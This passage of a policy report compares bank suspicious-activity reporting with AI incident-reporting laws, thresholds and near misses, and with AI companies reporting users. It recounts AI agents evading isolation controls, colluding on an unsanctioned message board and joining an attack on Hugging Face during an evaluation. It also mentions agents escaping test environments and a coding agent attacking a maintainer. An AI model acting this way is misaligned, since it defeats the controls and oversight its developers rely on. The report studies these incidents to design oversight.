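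The 60 percent figure overstates how many reports are read. FinCEN's system records whether somebody has viewed or downloaded a report, but portal users can download up to 5,000 reports in one session without reading them. The 4 percent figure understates use, because it covers only banks that keep a record of such inquiries, and an investigator who finds a useful address in a SAR may have no reason to call the bank. The share of SARs that somebody reads for a purpose must lie between these two figures, a range too wide to be much help in designing a reporting regime.

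GAO's count for currency reports is the most careful of these. Institutions filed more than 167 million reports from fiscal year 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement opened or downloaded about 9 million in FinCEN's portal. Several federal agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. For 2023 alone, GAO included those systems and found that agencies had accessed less than 3 percent of the reports filed over the decade. GAO acknowledges that its count could be too high or too low. The tax agency's system records an access whenever a page containing a report loads, even if nobody looks at the report. In FinCEN's portal, an investigator can read the main details on the results screen without leaving a record.

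Surveys of investigators are much more favourable. GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57 percent responded. It estimated that 72 percent had used SARs between 2015 and 2018 and 53 percent had used them frequently or almost always. Half found them very useful. An estimated 47 percent could not have obtained the information in SARs from another source.

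A FinCEN survey of about 1,400 database users found that 91 percent considered the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. According to a footnote, low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results, and GAO has found FinCEN's surveys unreliable. The Cato Institute objects that users' approval does not measure effectiveness, because people who receive a subsidy will always call it beneficial. The criticism is fair, since an agency that does not pay for reports will nearly always want more of them. In GAO's 2024 survey, an estimated 52 percent of law enforcement agencies thought they would benefit from a currency threshold below $10,000, even though they open so few of the reports they already receive.

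Bank reports also look more useful when one counts the share of investigations linked to a report than when one counts the share of reports linked to an investigation. FinCEN gives figures for five FBI programmes, including those on complex financial crime and international terrorism. Depending on the programme, between 15 and 48 percent of active investigations had a link to a SAR or a currency report in fiscal 2025. But only about 20,000 SARs named a subject of these programmes, roughly 0.4 percent of all the SARs filed that year. Officials defending the system are likely to quote the first figure and bank lobbyists the second, but the two are consistent because banks file vastly more reports than the FBI opens cases.

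A link between a report and a case also does not show that the report helped. According to FinCEN, 88.6 percent of the cases that the tax agency's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one bank report about the main subject. Two-thirds of the main subjects had a currency report, but anyone who runs a busy restaurant is likely to have one. The Cato Institute traces 11.7 percent of investigations to SARs, but that figure includes some that began with other bank reports. The share for SARs alone is around 10.4 percent.

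FinCEN also notes a 98 percent conviction rate in tax agency cases with bank reports, but it doesn't give the rate for cases without them, so we can't tell whether the reports made convictions more likely.

### Reports as an archive

Even if law enforcement follows up only one SAR in 25, the other 24 can still be useful, because investigators also search old SARs, and reports that mean little separately can be informative in combination.

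Suppose that over six years, three banks each report the same person for small, unexplained transfers. None of the reports justifies an investigation. Then the police arrest the person's business partner, search the reports for the person's name, and find three accounts, two addresses and a pattern of unexplained transfers. None of the reports was useful when it arrived, and the banks would have heard nothing from the police in the meantime.

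The FBI searches bank reports every month for information on its open cases and emails the results to the agents in charge, according to GAO. Investigators can also set up alerts for new reports that mention somebody they are interested in. Of the investigators who used bank reports in their cases, an estimated 92 percent at least occasionally found additional information about a subject, and 61 percent at least occasionally found that a report helped to narrow an investigation or rule one out. A report that clears somebody is useful, but a tally of arrests would count it as a failure.

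Much of this use goes unrecorded. SARs are confidential, and American prosecutors treat them much like tips from an informant. An investigator may learn from a SAR where a suspect banks, obtain the account records with a subpoena, and give prosecutors the records without the SAR, so the prosecutors do not know that a SAR contributed. GAO estimated that only 13 percent of agencies track their use of currency reports. GAO found separately that the United States has no comprehensive government-wide data on the results of the cases.

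Currency reporting may also help to expose criminals even when a report is never read or never filed. Officials told GAO that criminals know about the reports and change their behaviour to avoid them, often by structuring, which leads a bank to file a SAR.

This defence can justify almost any volume of reports, since nobody can prove that a report will never be useful. Data on when agencies open reports provide a partial check. Agencies had opened 5.7 percent of currency reports in the portal within three years of filing and 7.6 percent within nine years, though the nine-year figure covers only reports from 2014. Agencies do keep opening some older reports, but by 2023 more than 92 percent of the 2014 reports had not been opened in the portal.

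Many of the currency reports that agencies use have substitutes. An estimated 90 percent of agencies could have used SARs instead, and 64 percent could have done so with similar efficiency. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused currency reports, and FinCEN agreed. The tax agency's investigators objected that a higher reporting threshold would seriously harm their work.

A regulator that wanted to drop the least useful reports could get some guidance from which ones agencies open. The amount of money only weakly predicts whether a report will be opened. In 2023 agencies opened about 3.4 percent of currency reports above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below. The type of business that filed the report is a better predictor. Agencies opened nearly 10 percent of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money transfer companies, and less than 3 percent of those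 from banks and credit unions.

But frequent opening can also be a misleading sign of usefulness. Agencies opened 52 percent of the reports that listed more than 50 people, compared with 2.3 percent of all reports. Reports with that many names come up in more searches, and some officials complained that they produce false matches.

Bank reports are less useful when investigators can't search them by type of crime. Until 2018 the SAR form had no separate categories for human trafficking and human smuggling, so investigators of these crimes had no systematic way to find the relevant reports, according to GAO. Only about a quarter of them had used bank reports for this work between 2015 and 2018, compared with 89 percent of those working on fraud. Lack of familiarity with the reports may explain part of the gap, but investigators probably also missed some useful reports because they couldn't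 find them.

Bank reports suit an archive because the same names, addresses and account numbers recur from one report to the next. A report about an AI user could contain similar details, so several weak reports from different companies might add up to a strong case. An incident report about a model that escaped its test environment contains no suspect's name. Another engineer would have to search for it by the type of failure or the control that broke, which would work only if every company described these in the same way. Without such shared descriptions, an AI agency cannot use the example of bank reports to justify keeping a large number of unread incident reports.

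### Inspections in Italy

None of these figures shows how the quality of reports changes when the pressure on banks increases. Measuring that requires a rating of each report and a change in pressure that affects only some banks. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses both.

The study followed 736 Italian banks through 2012 and 2013. Supervisors from the central bank or from Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, inspected 325 of the banks on site. After 192 of the inspections, the supervisors took disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. In 77 of these cases, the reasons included failings in how the bank reported suspicious transactions.

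For every report in the data, the bank rates how risky it considers the transaction, and the financial intelligence unit then rates the report from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgement. Gara and colleagues treated a rating of 3 or more as high.

This let them test two theories against each other. If inspections produced only more low-rated reports, that would support Takáts's theory. An increase in informative reports would better fit an alternative model by Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro (2009), in which a supervisor can assess how much effort a bank puts into its reporting.

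Gara and colleagues compared the change in reporting at each inspected bank, from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after, with the change at uninspected banks over the same period. Simply comparing inspected banks with the rest would have been misleading, because large banks file far more reports and supervisors may also be more likely to visit them. In their preferred version, they gave more weight to uninspected banks that had resembled the inspected ones beforehand in type, size, region, volume of business and reporting record. The two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible.

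Banks filed more reports after being inspected than they otherwise would have, mainly when the inspection ended in disciplinary action. Both high-rated and low-rated reports increased, and Gara and colleagues conclude that oversight increased the quantity of information without reducing its quality.

Whether quality held up depends on what one means by it. The paper also gives simple averages for the inspected banks, before any statistical adjustment:

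| Average per bank per quarter | Before inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 22 | 40 |
| High rating from the intelligence unit | 12 | 19 |
| Low rating from the intelligence unit | 10 | 21 |
| Share with a high rating | 55% | 47% |

(The original table seems to swap the names of the two ratings in its "after" half, but the averages for the whole period show which is which.)

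The number of high-rated reports rose by more than half, but the number of low-rated ones more than doubled. Only about 38 percent of the additional reports had a high rating. In the terms used for AI reports, recall probably went up and precision went down. The banks themselves noticed no decline, since they rated about two-thirds of their reports as high-risk both before and after.

A few big banks account for most of the increase in these averages, since the median inspected bank filed two reports a quarter both before and after its inspection. The averages after inspection also cover a somewhat larger set of banks. The adjusted comparison is much better evidence than these averages that inspections caused a rise in good reports, but it does not show that the share of good reports stayed the same.

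Even if the share did fall this much, most agencies would want the additional reports, because nearly four in ten of them look serious. An agency that already can't read the reports it gets might not.

The study has other weaknesses. All four authors worked at the Bank of Italy, two of them in its intelligence unit, so they were evaluating their own employer's inspections. Supervisors did not choose which banks to inspect at random, so an unrecorded reason for inspecting a bank could also explain a change in its reporting. The intelligence unit's rating is an early judgement of a report, and nobody knows how many high-rated reports led to a conviction.

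The more important limitation is that Gara and colleagues did not have enough data to separate reprimand letters from heavy fines, and many of the disciplinary actions may have been mild. Takáts would also expect good reports to rise after inspections if Italian banks had been under too little pressure to begin with.

### Did Italian banks cry wolf?

A second Italian study seems to contradict the first. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) looked at the years after Italy changed its reporting rules in 2009. Until then, banks had mostly applied fixed criteria for what to report. Under the new "risk-based" approach, they had to judge for themselves, using what they knew about each customer. The main purpose was to reduce useless reports without missing many more launderers.

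In the model, each transaction comes with some evidence for or against laundering, and the bank files a report when that evidence is above a threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold, it misses fewer guilty customers but reports more innocent ones.

The right threshold for reporting a customer depends on its purpose. A would-be launderer compares the risk of being reported if guilty with the risk of being reported if innocent. Reporting deters best when the gap between these risks is widest, which happens when the threshold is set at the point where guilty and innocent customers are equally likely to produce the evidence. But if most customers are innocent, a bank that only wants to minimize mistakes should set the threshold higher, because it will avoid many more false alarms than it will miss launderers. Some of the false alarms that make a reporting regime look wasteful may therefore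 be necessary to deter crime.

dalla Pellegrina and colleagues tested this on Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012. Nobody can observe the bar directly, so they estimated it from the number of reports in a province relative to the crimes that generate dirty money, such as drug trafficking and fraud. They took more reports per crime as a sign of a lower bar. They then examined how this estimate moved with the volume of reports and with the rate of laundering known to the police, and used the national share of reports that the intelligence unit dismissed as their measure of false alarms. They conclude that banks probably lowered the bar. False alarms seem to have increased, missed cases seem to have become rarer, and bankers were "likely to 'cry wolf'".

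This is weaker evidence than the inspection study. The estimate of the bar is calculated from the number of reports, so we should expect the two to move together. More reports per crime could also mean that banks had become better at spotting laundering. The conclusion about missed cases comes only from the model, because no data on them exist. The share of reports that the intelligence unit dismisses depends on the unit's workload and practices as well as on the banks. The unit had a large backlog in these years and later changed how it processed reports.

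The study also offers little evidence about penalties for banks, because the sanctions in its model fall on launderers and the 2009 change was to the reporting rule. If bankers did start reporting weaker suspicions, it may be because they now had to defend their own judgement, whereas before they could point to a list of criteria. A regulator who replaces a precise definition with "use your judgement" may therefore get more defensive filing, even without raising fines.

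The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. Gara and colleagues found more good reports, and their averages suggest an even bigger increase in poor ones. dalla Pellegrina and colleagues infer fewer missed cases and more false alarms. Both results describe banks reporting a wider range of transactions. The 2022 study calls this crying wolf, but Takáts used the phrase for something much worse, a flood of reports that gives the government no information.

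### The Dutch comparison

Unger and van Waarden (2009) compared the Netherlands with the United States after both had moved from fixed criteria to the risk-based approach. As Gara and colleagues summarise the study, reports became more informative only in the Netherlands, while American banks just filed more of them. Unger and van Waarden attributed the difference to supervisors, who taught banks how to comply in the Netherlands but preferred harsh sanctions to persuasion in the United States. Over-reporting also fell in the Netherlands, according to dalla Pellegrina and colleagues.

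The explanation is plausible and fits Takáts's theory well. But the two countries differ in many other ways, such as the size of their banking systems and how readily people sue each other, and comparing only two cases cannot show which difference mattered. Gara and colleagues also cite research from Malaysia in which awareness programmes, or simply evidence that the reporting system worked, improved compliance. This research gives some further support for persuasion, though it comes from a very different banking system.

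The Netherlands may once have had few reports, but it had many by 2017. FIU-the Netherlands' *FIU Annual Review 2017* (2023) records about 361,000 reports of unusual transactions for that year, or about two for every 100 of the country's roughly 17 million inhabitants. The United States had 0.7 SARs per 100 people in 2019. This comparison overstates Dutch reporting, because "unusual" is a broader category than "suspicious". Still, the later Dutch figures count against citing the Netherlands as proof that gentle supervision keeps the number of reports down.

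### Does pressure lower quality?

There is good evidence that pressure makes banks file more. The Italian inspections show this most clearly, and the American trend is consistent with it. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, far more than in the early 2000s, and SAR filings reached a new high. But those penalties came from only three cases, and they cannot explain growth in filings that began many years earlier.

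There is weaker evidence that the share of good reports falls as the number of reports grows. Both Italian studies support this, but the first relies on unadjusted averages and the second on a chain of assumptions. Some decline is almost inevitable, because a bank that already reports its most suspicious customers can only add less suspicious ones, unless pressure to report also makes it investigate better.

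These studies don't directly support the strongest claim, that heavy pressure makes reports worthless. The claim also fits poorly with GAO's finding that half of the American investigators it asked called SARs very useful, which they would probably not have done if banks had stopped distinguishing between customers. American banks may still be well past the point where another report is worth the cost of filing it. Surveys can't settle that, because respondents are asked whether the reports are useful, not whether half as many would have been nearly as useful.

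Italy could test the effect of pressure because its intelligence unit rates every report. FinCEN can tell whether somebody has opened a report, which is much less informative than a rating. An agency that receives a few dozen AI reports a year could easily rate each one from the start, and could then compare the ratings from before and after the legislature changed the penalties.

The way Italian supervisors apply pressure may also help explain why good reports increased. When inspectors find a suspicious transaction that a bank did not report, they first ask the bank to explain why, and propose a penalty only if the explanation is inadequate. An Italian bank that had a good reason not to file can therefore avoid a penalty, which is impossible in Takáts's model. Gara and colleagues did not test whether this practice contributed to the increase, but an AI regulator with access to company logs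 could copy it more easily than any other feature of the Italian system.

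## Which AI incidents and near misses must be reported

Most laws on AI incidents require a report only after harm occurs, so a company that sees its model do something alarming may not have to tell the government if nobody was hurt. Banks, by contrast, must report suspicious transactions, often long before anyone knows whether a crime took place.

### The present tests

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

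- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

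A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

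In California, a model deceiving its developer is the only kind of incident that can be reportable without any injury or damage. If thieves copy a model's weights, the company does not have to report the theft to the state until it leads to a death or an injury, and the company may be the last to hear about that harm.

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories. So does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a text from before final passage. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to two law firms' summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, though many of the Illinois duties start in 2028. They improve on California's law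 by starting the duty to report once a company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting by never reaching a formal conclusion.

The European categories are wider and set no numerical thresholds. The AI Act, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies this test to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies it to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can follow the EU's Code of Practice to comply. The code sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including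 the theft of model weights, so it comes closer than the Act to covering a theft before anyone has used the stolen model.

| Law | Must harm have occurred? | Does internal testing count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, unless the model deceived its developer | Yes, except deception in a test designed to provoke it |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California |
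| AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois, from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | Disputed |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Mostly, but it also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Disputed |

The three states' reporting rules cover internal testing because their definitions include any frontier model, released or not. Their reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover internal testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

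### The Hugging Face case

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

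California officials said this did not meet SB 53's threshold. Two of the law's four categories require a death or an injury and a third requires a disaster, so only the fourth, deception of the developer, could have applied. The agents certainly got around a control by talking to each other when they were supposed to be isolated. But OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the agents exploited mistakes and deceived nobody, that an evaluation of hacking is a test designed to provoke such behaviour, or that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

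OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI. This doesn't show that European law required it to, because a cautious company may notify a regulator without conceding that it has to.

Earlier versions of both the California and the New York law had wider tests. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed the changes legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns. One change limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

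New York's legislature had first passed a much broader test, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It covered four kinds of event:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request
- the theft, escape or accidental release of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

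An event of this kind counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was harmed. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face hack would very probably have qualified, since the agents acted on their own and the controls failed. The two states therefore had a test that fitted the hack, or came close, but they dropped it before the hack happened.

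From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of an incident.

### Ten incidents put to the test

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such tests work on a wider set of cases. It drew eight criteria from AI laws and from rules in other fields, such as public health and banking, and arranged them as a series of gates. The early gates are whether AI was a cause and whether the subject is excluded, as military uses often are. The later ones are whether the event belongs on a short list for immediate escalation, whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents, how severe the harm is on a scale of 1 to 5, whether it crosses borders, whether it is reversible, and whether the event was a near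 miss.

They then took ten incidents through the gates, asking at each gate what evidence would have been available at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed. "Escalate" means the incident calls for international coordination, "alert" means other countries should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

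| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
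| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted false stories in AI training data | Escalate |

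The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an obvious AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events. The Grok images and the psychological harm met the criteria only because one gate allowed the assessors to treat thousands of minor events as a single large one.

Even then, the result is not quite convincing. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases passed the severity gate, which requires level 4, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the written scale. The assessors' judgement seems to have decided these cases more than the criteria did. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently and that ten incidents cannot represent every risk.

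The exercise tested their own criteria, not the laws. SB 53 seems to cover far fewer of the same ten incidents, since none clearly qualifies for reporting on the facts given. The espionage campaign caused no known deaths. People have died in the cases of psychological harm, but a chatbot that encourages a delusion is not obviously out of its developer's control. The targeting systems may have contributed to deaths, but nothing suggests they are frontier models. The school shooting raises the separate question of when a company should report a user.

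The list of ten includes an AI-assisted attack on critical national infrastructure in several countries. A law on catastrophic risk was never meant to cover all ten, but a state that wants early warning of catastrophes would presumably want to hear about that attack.

### Why the tests miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns in current rules that lead to missed incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm for events that are dangerous before anyone is hurt. A developer may discover that its model helped someone work on a weapon, or that its weights were leaked or stolen, without ever learning what happened next. The police or a hospital may see the harm without knowing that AI was involved, so neither they nor the developer can tell that the legal test has been met.

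SB 53 requires reports of even fewer thefts of model weights than Gomez and colleagues suggest. They write that a theft counts if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the act's whistleblower protections, in the Labor Code. The reporting duty uses a definition in the Business and Professions Code, which leaves out property damage. So if thieves used a stolen model to empty thousands of bank accounts, the theft category would not apply, and the catastrophe category would apply only if losses exceeded $1 billion.

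Some rules also assess every incident separately. SB 53, for example, refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents up. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. A million such images may be a severe harm even if each one is a moderate harm.

Some tests are also impossible to apply in practice. Before a developer can report a breach of fundamental-rights law, it has to work out which laws are relevant, what would breach each of them and how a breach would show up in its data. By contrast, SB 53 sets clear thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for catastrophic risks, but one injury is enough if the developer has lost control of a model. Gomez and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the law's numbers are far too high. As they point out, though, the law would not cover a data breach that caused documented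 psychological harm to some of 10,000 affected users.

The last pattern is looking for an event when the problem is a continuing condition. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This didn't begin on a particular day, so there was no moment when somebody should have filed a report.

### Tests that do not wait for harm

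To get reports early, the International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox or SARS. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI, with three entries: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. They would reserve the list for situations where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

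A list like this works best for events that are rare and unmistakable, such as the theft of model weights. Help with weapons would need a much tighter definition, because a popular chatbot receives many innocent questions about toxic chemicals, and a company that had to report every doubtful answer would soon file reports in large numbers, as banks do. Loss of control may be under-reported, because a company will be slow to use that phrase about its own model.

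An alternative to SB 53's two very high thresholds is to use several moderate ones, as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does for computer failures at financial companies. Gomez and colleagues list DORA's thresholds as more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, at least two member states affected, and a cost above €100,000.

A bank can check most of these thresholds within a day or two, because it knows who its clients are and when its systems went down. An AI developer usually cannot count the victims of what its model did on other people's systems. Thresholds for AI should therefore use quantities in the developer's own logs, such as how many outside systems an agent entered, how long it ran before staff stopped it and how many agents took part. The Hugging Face hack involved about 700 agents, so it would have passed almost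 any threshold based on the number of agents.

The number of thresholds an event must pass to be reported matters as much as where each threshold is set. Suppose there are four, and each wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless events, independently of the others. If passing one is enough, the company reports about 19 percent of harmless events. If an event must pass at least two, the company reports about 1.4 percent. But the stricter rule misses an event that is extreme in only one respect, such as a single agent that gets into a power grid for ten minutes.

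DORA also requires financial companies to group related failures that have the same root cause. Unlike most of these options, grouping can improve recall while reducing the number of reports. For example, a day of Grok images at the peak rate would come to about 160,000, and one report on the missing safeguard would be much more useful than a separate report on each image.

It is hard to decide which events to group together. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unsolved problem. If a company has to know the cause before it can group events, it has an excuse to delay, and a company that dislikes filing can assign everything to a single vague cause. Some patterns are also invisible to any one company. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues think that even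 pooled data from every AI developer would not have revealed them.

For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest an approach like the one banks use to monitor fraud. A bank expects some losses and issues an alert when they move outside the normal range. Similarly, an AI company would report when the rate of a particular harm rose abnormally.

Tracking counts over time works much better for common harms than for rare ones. If cases arose independently, chance alone would typically move a weekly count of 500,000 people by only about 700, so even a 1 percent rise, or 5,000 people, would stand out. A bigger worry is that a company might change how it detects the relevant conversations, which would move the count even if the harm stayed the same. But if developers had an average of four serious agent escapes a year, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year out of twenty,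 so a doubling would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

A rate alert also treats the starting level as normal, so it would never go off if the number of distressed users stayed at 500,000 a week. Gomez and colleagues want agreed categories of harm and continuous monitoring in place before anyone sets a normal range, because otherwise each company will choose its own.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, explaining why it does not threaten national security. They would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that document. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes this as a way to avoid both missed threats and unnecessary alarms. It also warns against complicated definitions, because attackers can do more damage while a company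 works out whether an event must be reported.

The proposal covers models that are about to be released, but the same trigger could apply to testing. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that agents under evaluation could not reach the internet, it would have had to file a report when staff first saw them do so, weeks before the Hugging Face hack. The weakness is that companies decide what to claim, so one that claims little will have little to report. A regulator would therefore need the power to reject vague documents.

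### Near to what?

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require reports of near misses, although international aviation rules require countries to investigate near misses and banking rules include them in risk assessments.

A legislature that followed this advice would first have to specify what outcome a near miss avoided. For Wei and Heim, a near miss is an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, instead defines near misses in relation to a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits or safeguards its operator has set. A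 control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect any outsider. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

If an agent escapes its test environment and accesses the internet but harms nobody, Wei and Heim would call it a near miss. Under the federal guidance it is an incident, and a near miss would be something like a gap in the test environment that staff closed before any agent found it. Such gaps must be far more common than escapes, so a law that used the term "near miss" without defining it could produce either a few reports or a great many, depending on which meaning companies chose.

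Requiring reports of control incidents, whether or not they cause harm, would provide most of the benefit that GovAI wants. The requirement would cover the Hugging Face hack and probably the earlier episodes in which agents reached the internet without permission. A binding law would need to extend the federal definition, which leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by planting hidden instructions on a web page that the agent read.

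Near misses are more common than disasters and can teach the same lessons, because the same broken control may cause no harm one time and a disaster the next. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. But a company can easily hide a near miss, so a legal duty to report may bring in few reports unless audits or legal protection support it.

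### How many more reports?

The main objection to a low reporting threshold is that it produces too many reports, and the GDPR shows that this is a serious problem. Its low threshold for reporting data breaches led to hundreds of calls a week to the British regulator, many of them unnecessary. Europe's data protection authorities now support raising the threshold.

This experience applies only partly to AI, because the calls came from organisations across Britain that hold personal data, whereas only a handful of companies are frontier developers. Europe's proposed remedy would raise the level of risk at which an incident must be reported, without requiring that harm has occurred. American legislators who feared too many AI reports could also have set a higher risk threshold without requiring harm.

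The hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found at least 82 harmless incidents for every one that caused major harm. The table gives a rough estimate of the extra load, assuming that AI incidents have the same ratio and that companies report every case.

| Serious AI incidents a year | Near misses a year | All reports a year | Reports a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 164 | 166 | 3 |
| 5 | 410 | 415 | 8 |
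| 20 | 1,640 | 1,660 | 32 |

Adding near misses multiplies the number of reports by 83, but the staff needed to review them would still be small. If each report takes an analyst one day, the reports in the middle row would need about two people. Those in the bottom row would need about eight, which is still a small office by the standards of bank supervision.

The ratio could easily be wrong for AI. Hospital staff have to notice an error and decide to write it up, while an AI company's software can log every odd step an agent takes. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100 million tasks a year. If one task in 100,000 comes close to breaching a control, the company has 1,000 near misses. If one in 1,000 comes close, the company has 100,000, which is more reports than any agency could read. The number depends almost entirely on how the law defines "close", which is another reason to require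 individual reports only when an agent has got past a control.

Periodic summaries are the obvious way to handle the rest. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and New York and Illinois have similar rules. Counts of near misses could go in the same document. Five companies would then send 20 summaries a year instead of the 410 separate reports in the middle row of the table. If companies also reported how many tasks their agents had carried out, the counts would provide the normal range that rate alerts need.

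However, a summary is a poor way to warn the agency of a coming accident. Suppose a warning sign appears three weeks before an accident, as something similar did before the Hugging Face hack. A quarter has 13 weeks, so a quarterly summary would arrive between the warning sign and the accident only about 3 times in 13, even if the company wrote it instantly and the agency read it the same day. A summary also lets the company choose the categories, and an entry such as "network policy exceptions: 41" could include the one event that mattered without identifying it.

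Gomez and colleagues ask whether a near miss revealed a way of failing that could affect other systems. Their criterion suggests that a company could report the first near miss of each new type promptly and in full, and include later ones of the same type in the summary only as a count. If the 410 near misses in the example fell into 40 types, the agency would receive 40 full reports a year, fewer than one a week. The company would still decide what counted as a new type, so the agency would need to check some of the counted events against the original logs.

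## When AI companies should report their users

An AI company that reports a user is in roughly the same position as a bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR), but it has weaker evidence. The company mostly sees what people type, whereas a bank sees what its customers do with their money. Very few people who type something violent go on to hurt anyone.

### From a flag to a referral

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company scans ChatGPT conversations with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that compare files with known harmful ones. Trained staff then read what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier activity. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If a conversation shows "an imminent and credible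 risk of harm to others", OpenAI tells the police. Anthropic also screens conversations as they happen, using versions of its Claude models as classifiers.

To ban a user, a reviewer only has to decide whether they broke the company's rules, and the user can appeal, whereas reporting a user requires predicting what a stranger will do. OpenAI therefore doesn't report most of the users it bans for violence. But after a ban, the company can no longer see what that person is doing, and they can open another account or switch to another chatbot.

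OpenAI points suicidal users to help lines and, to respect their privacy, does not automatically refer them to the police, as CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it, but they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" and so did not refer it to the police.

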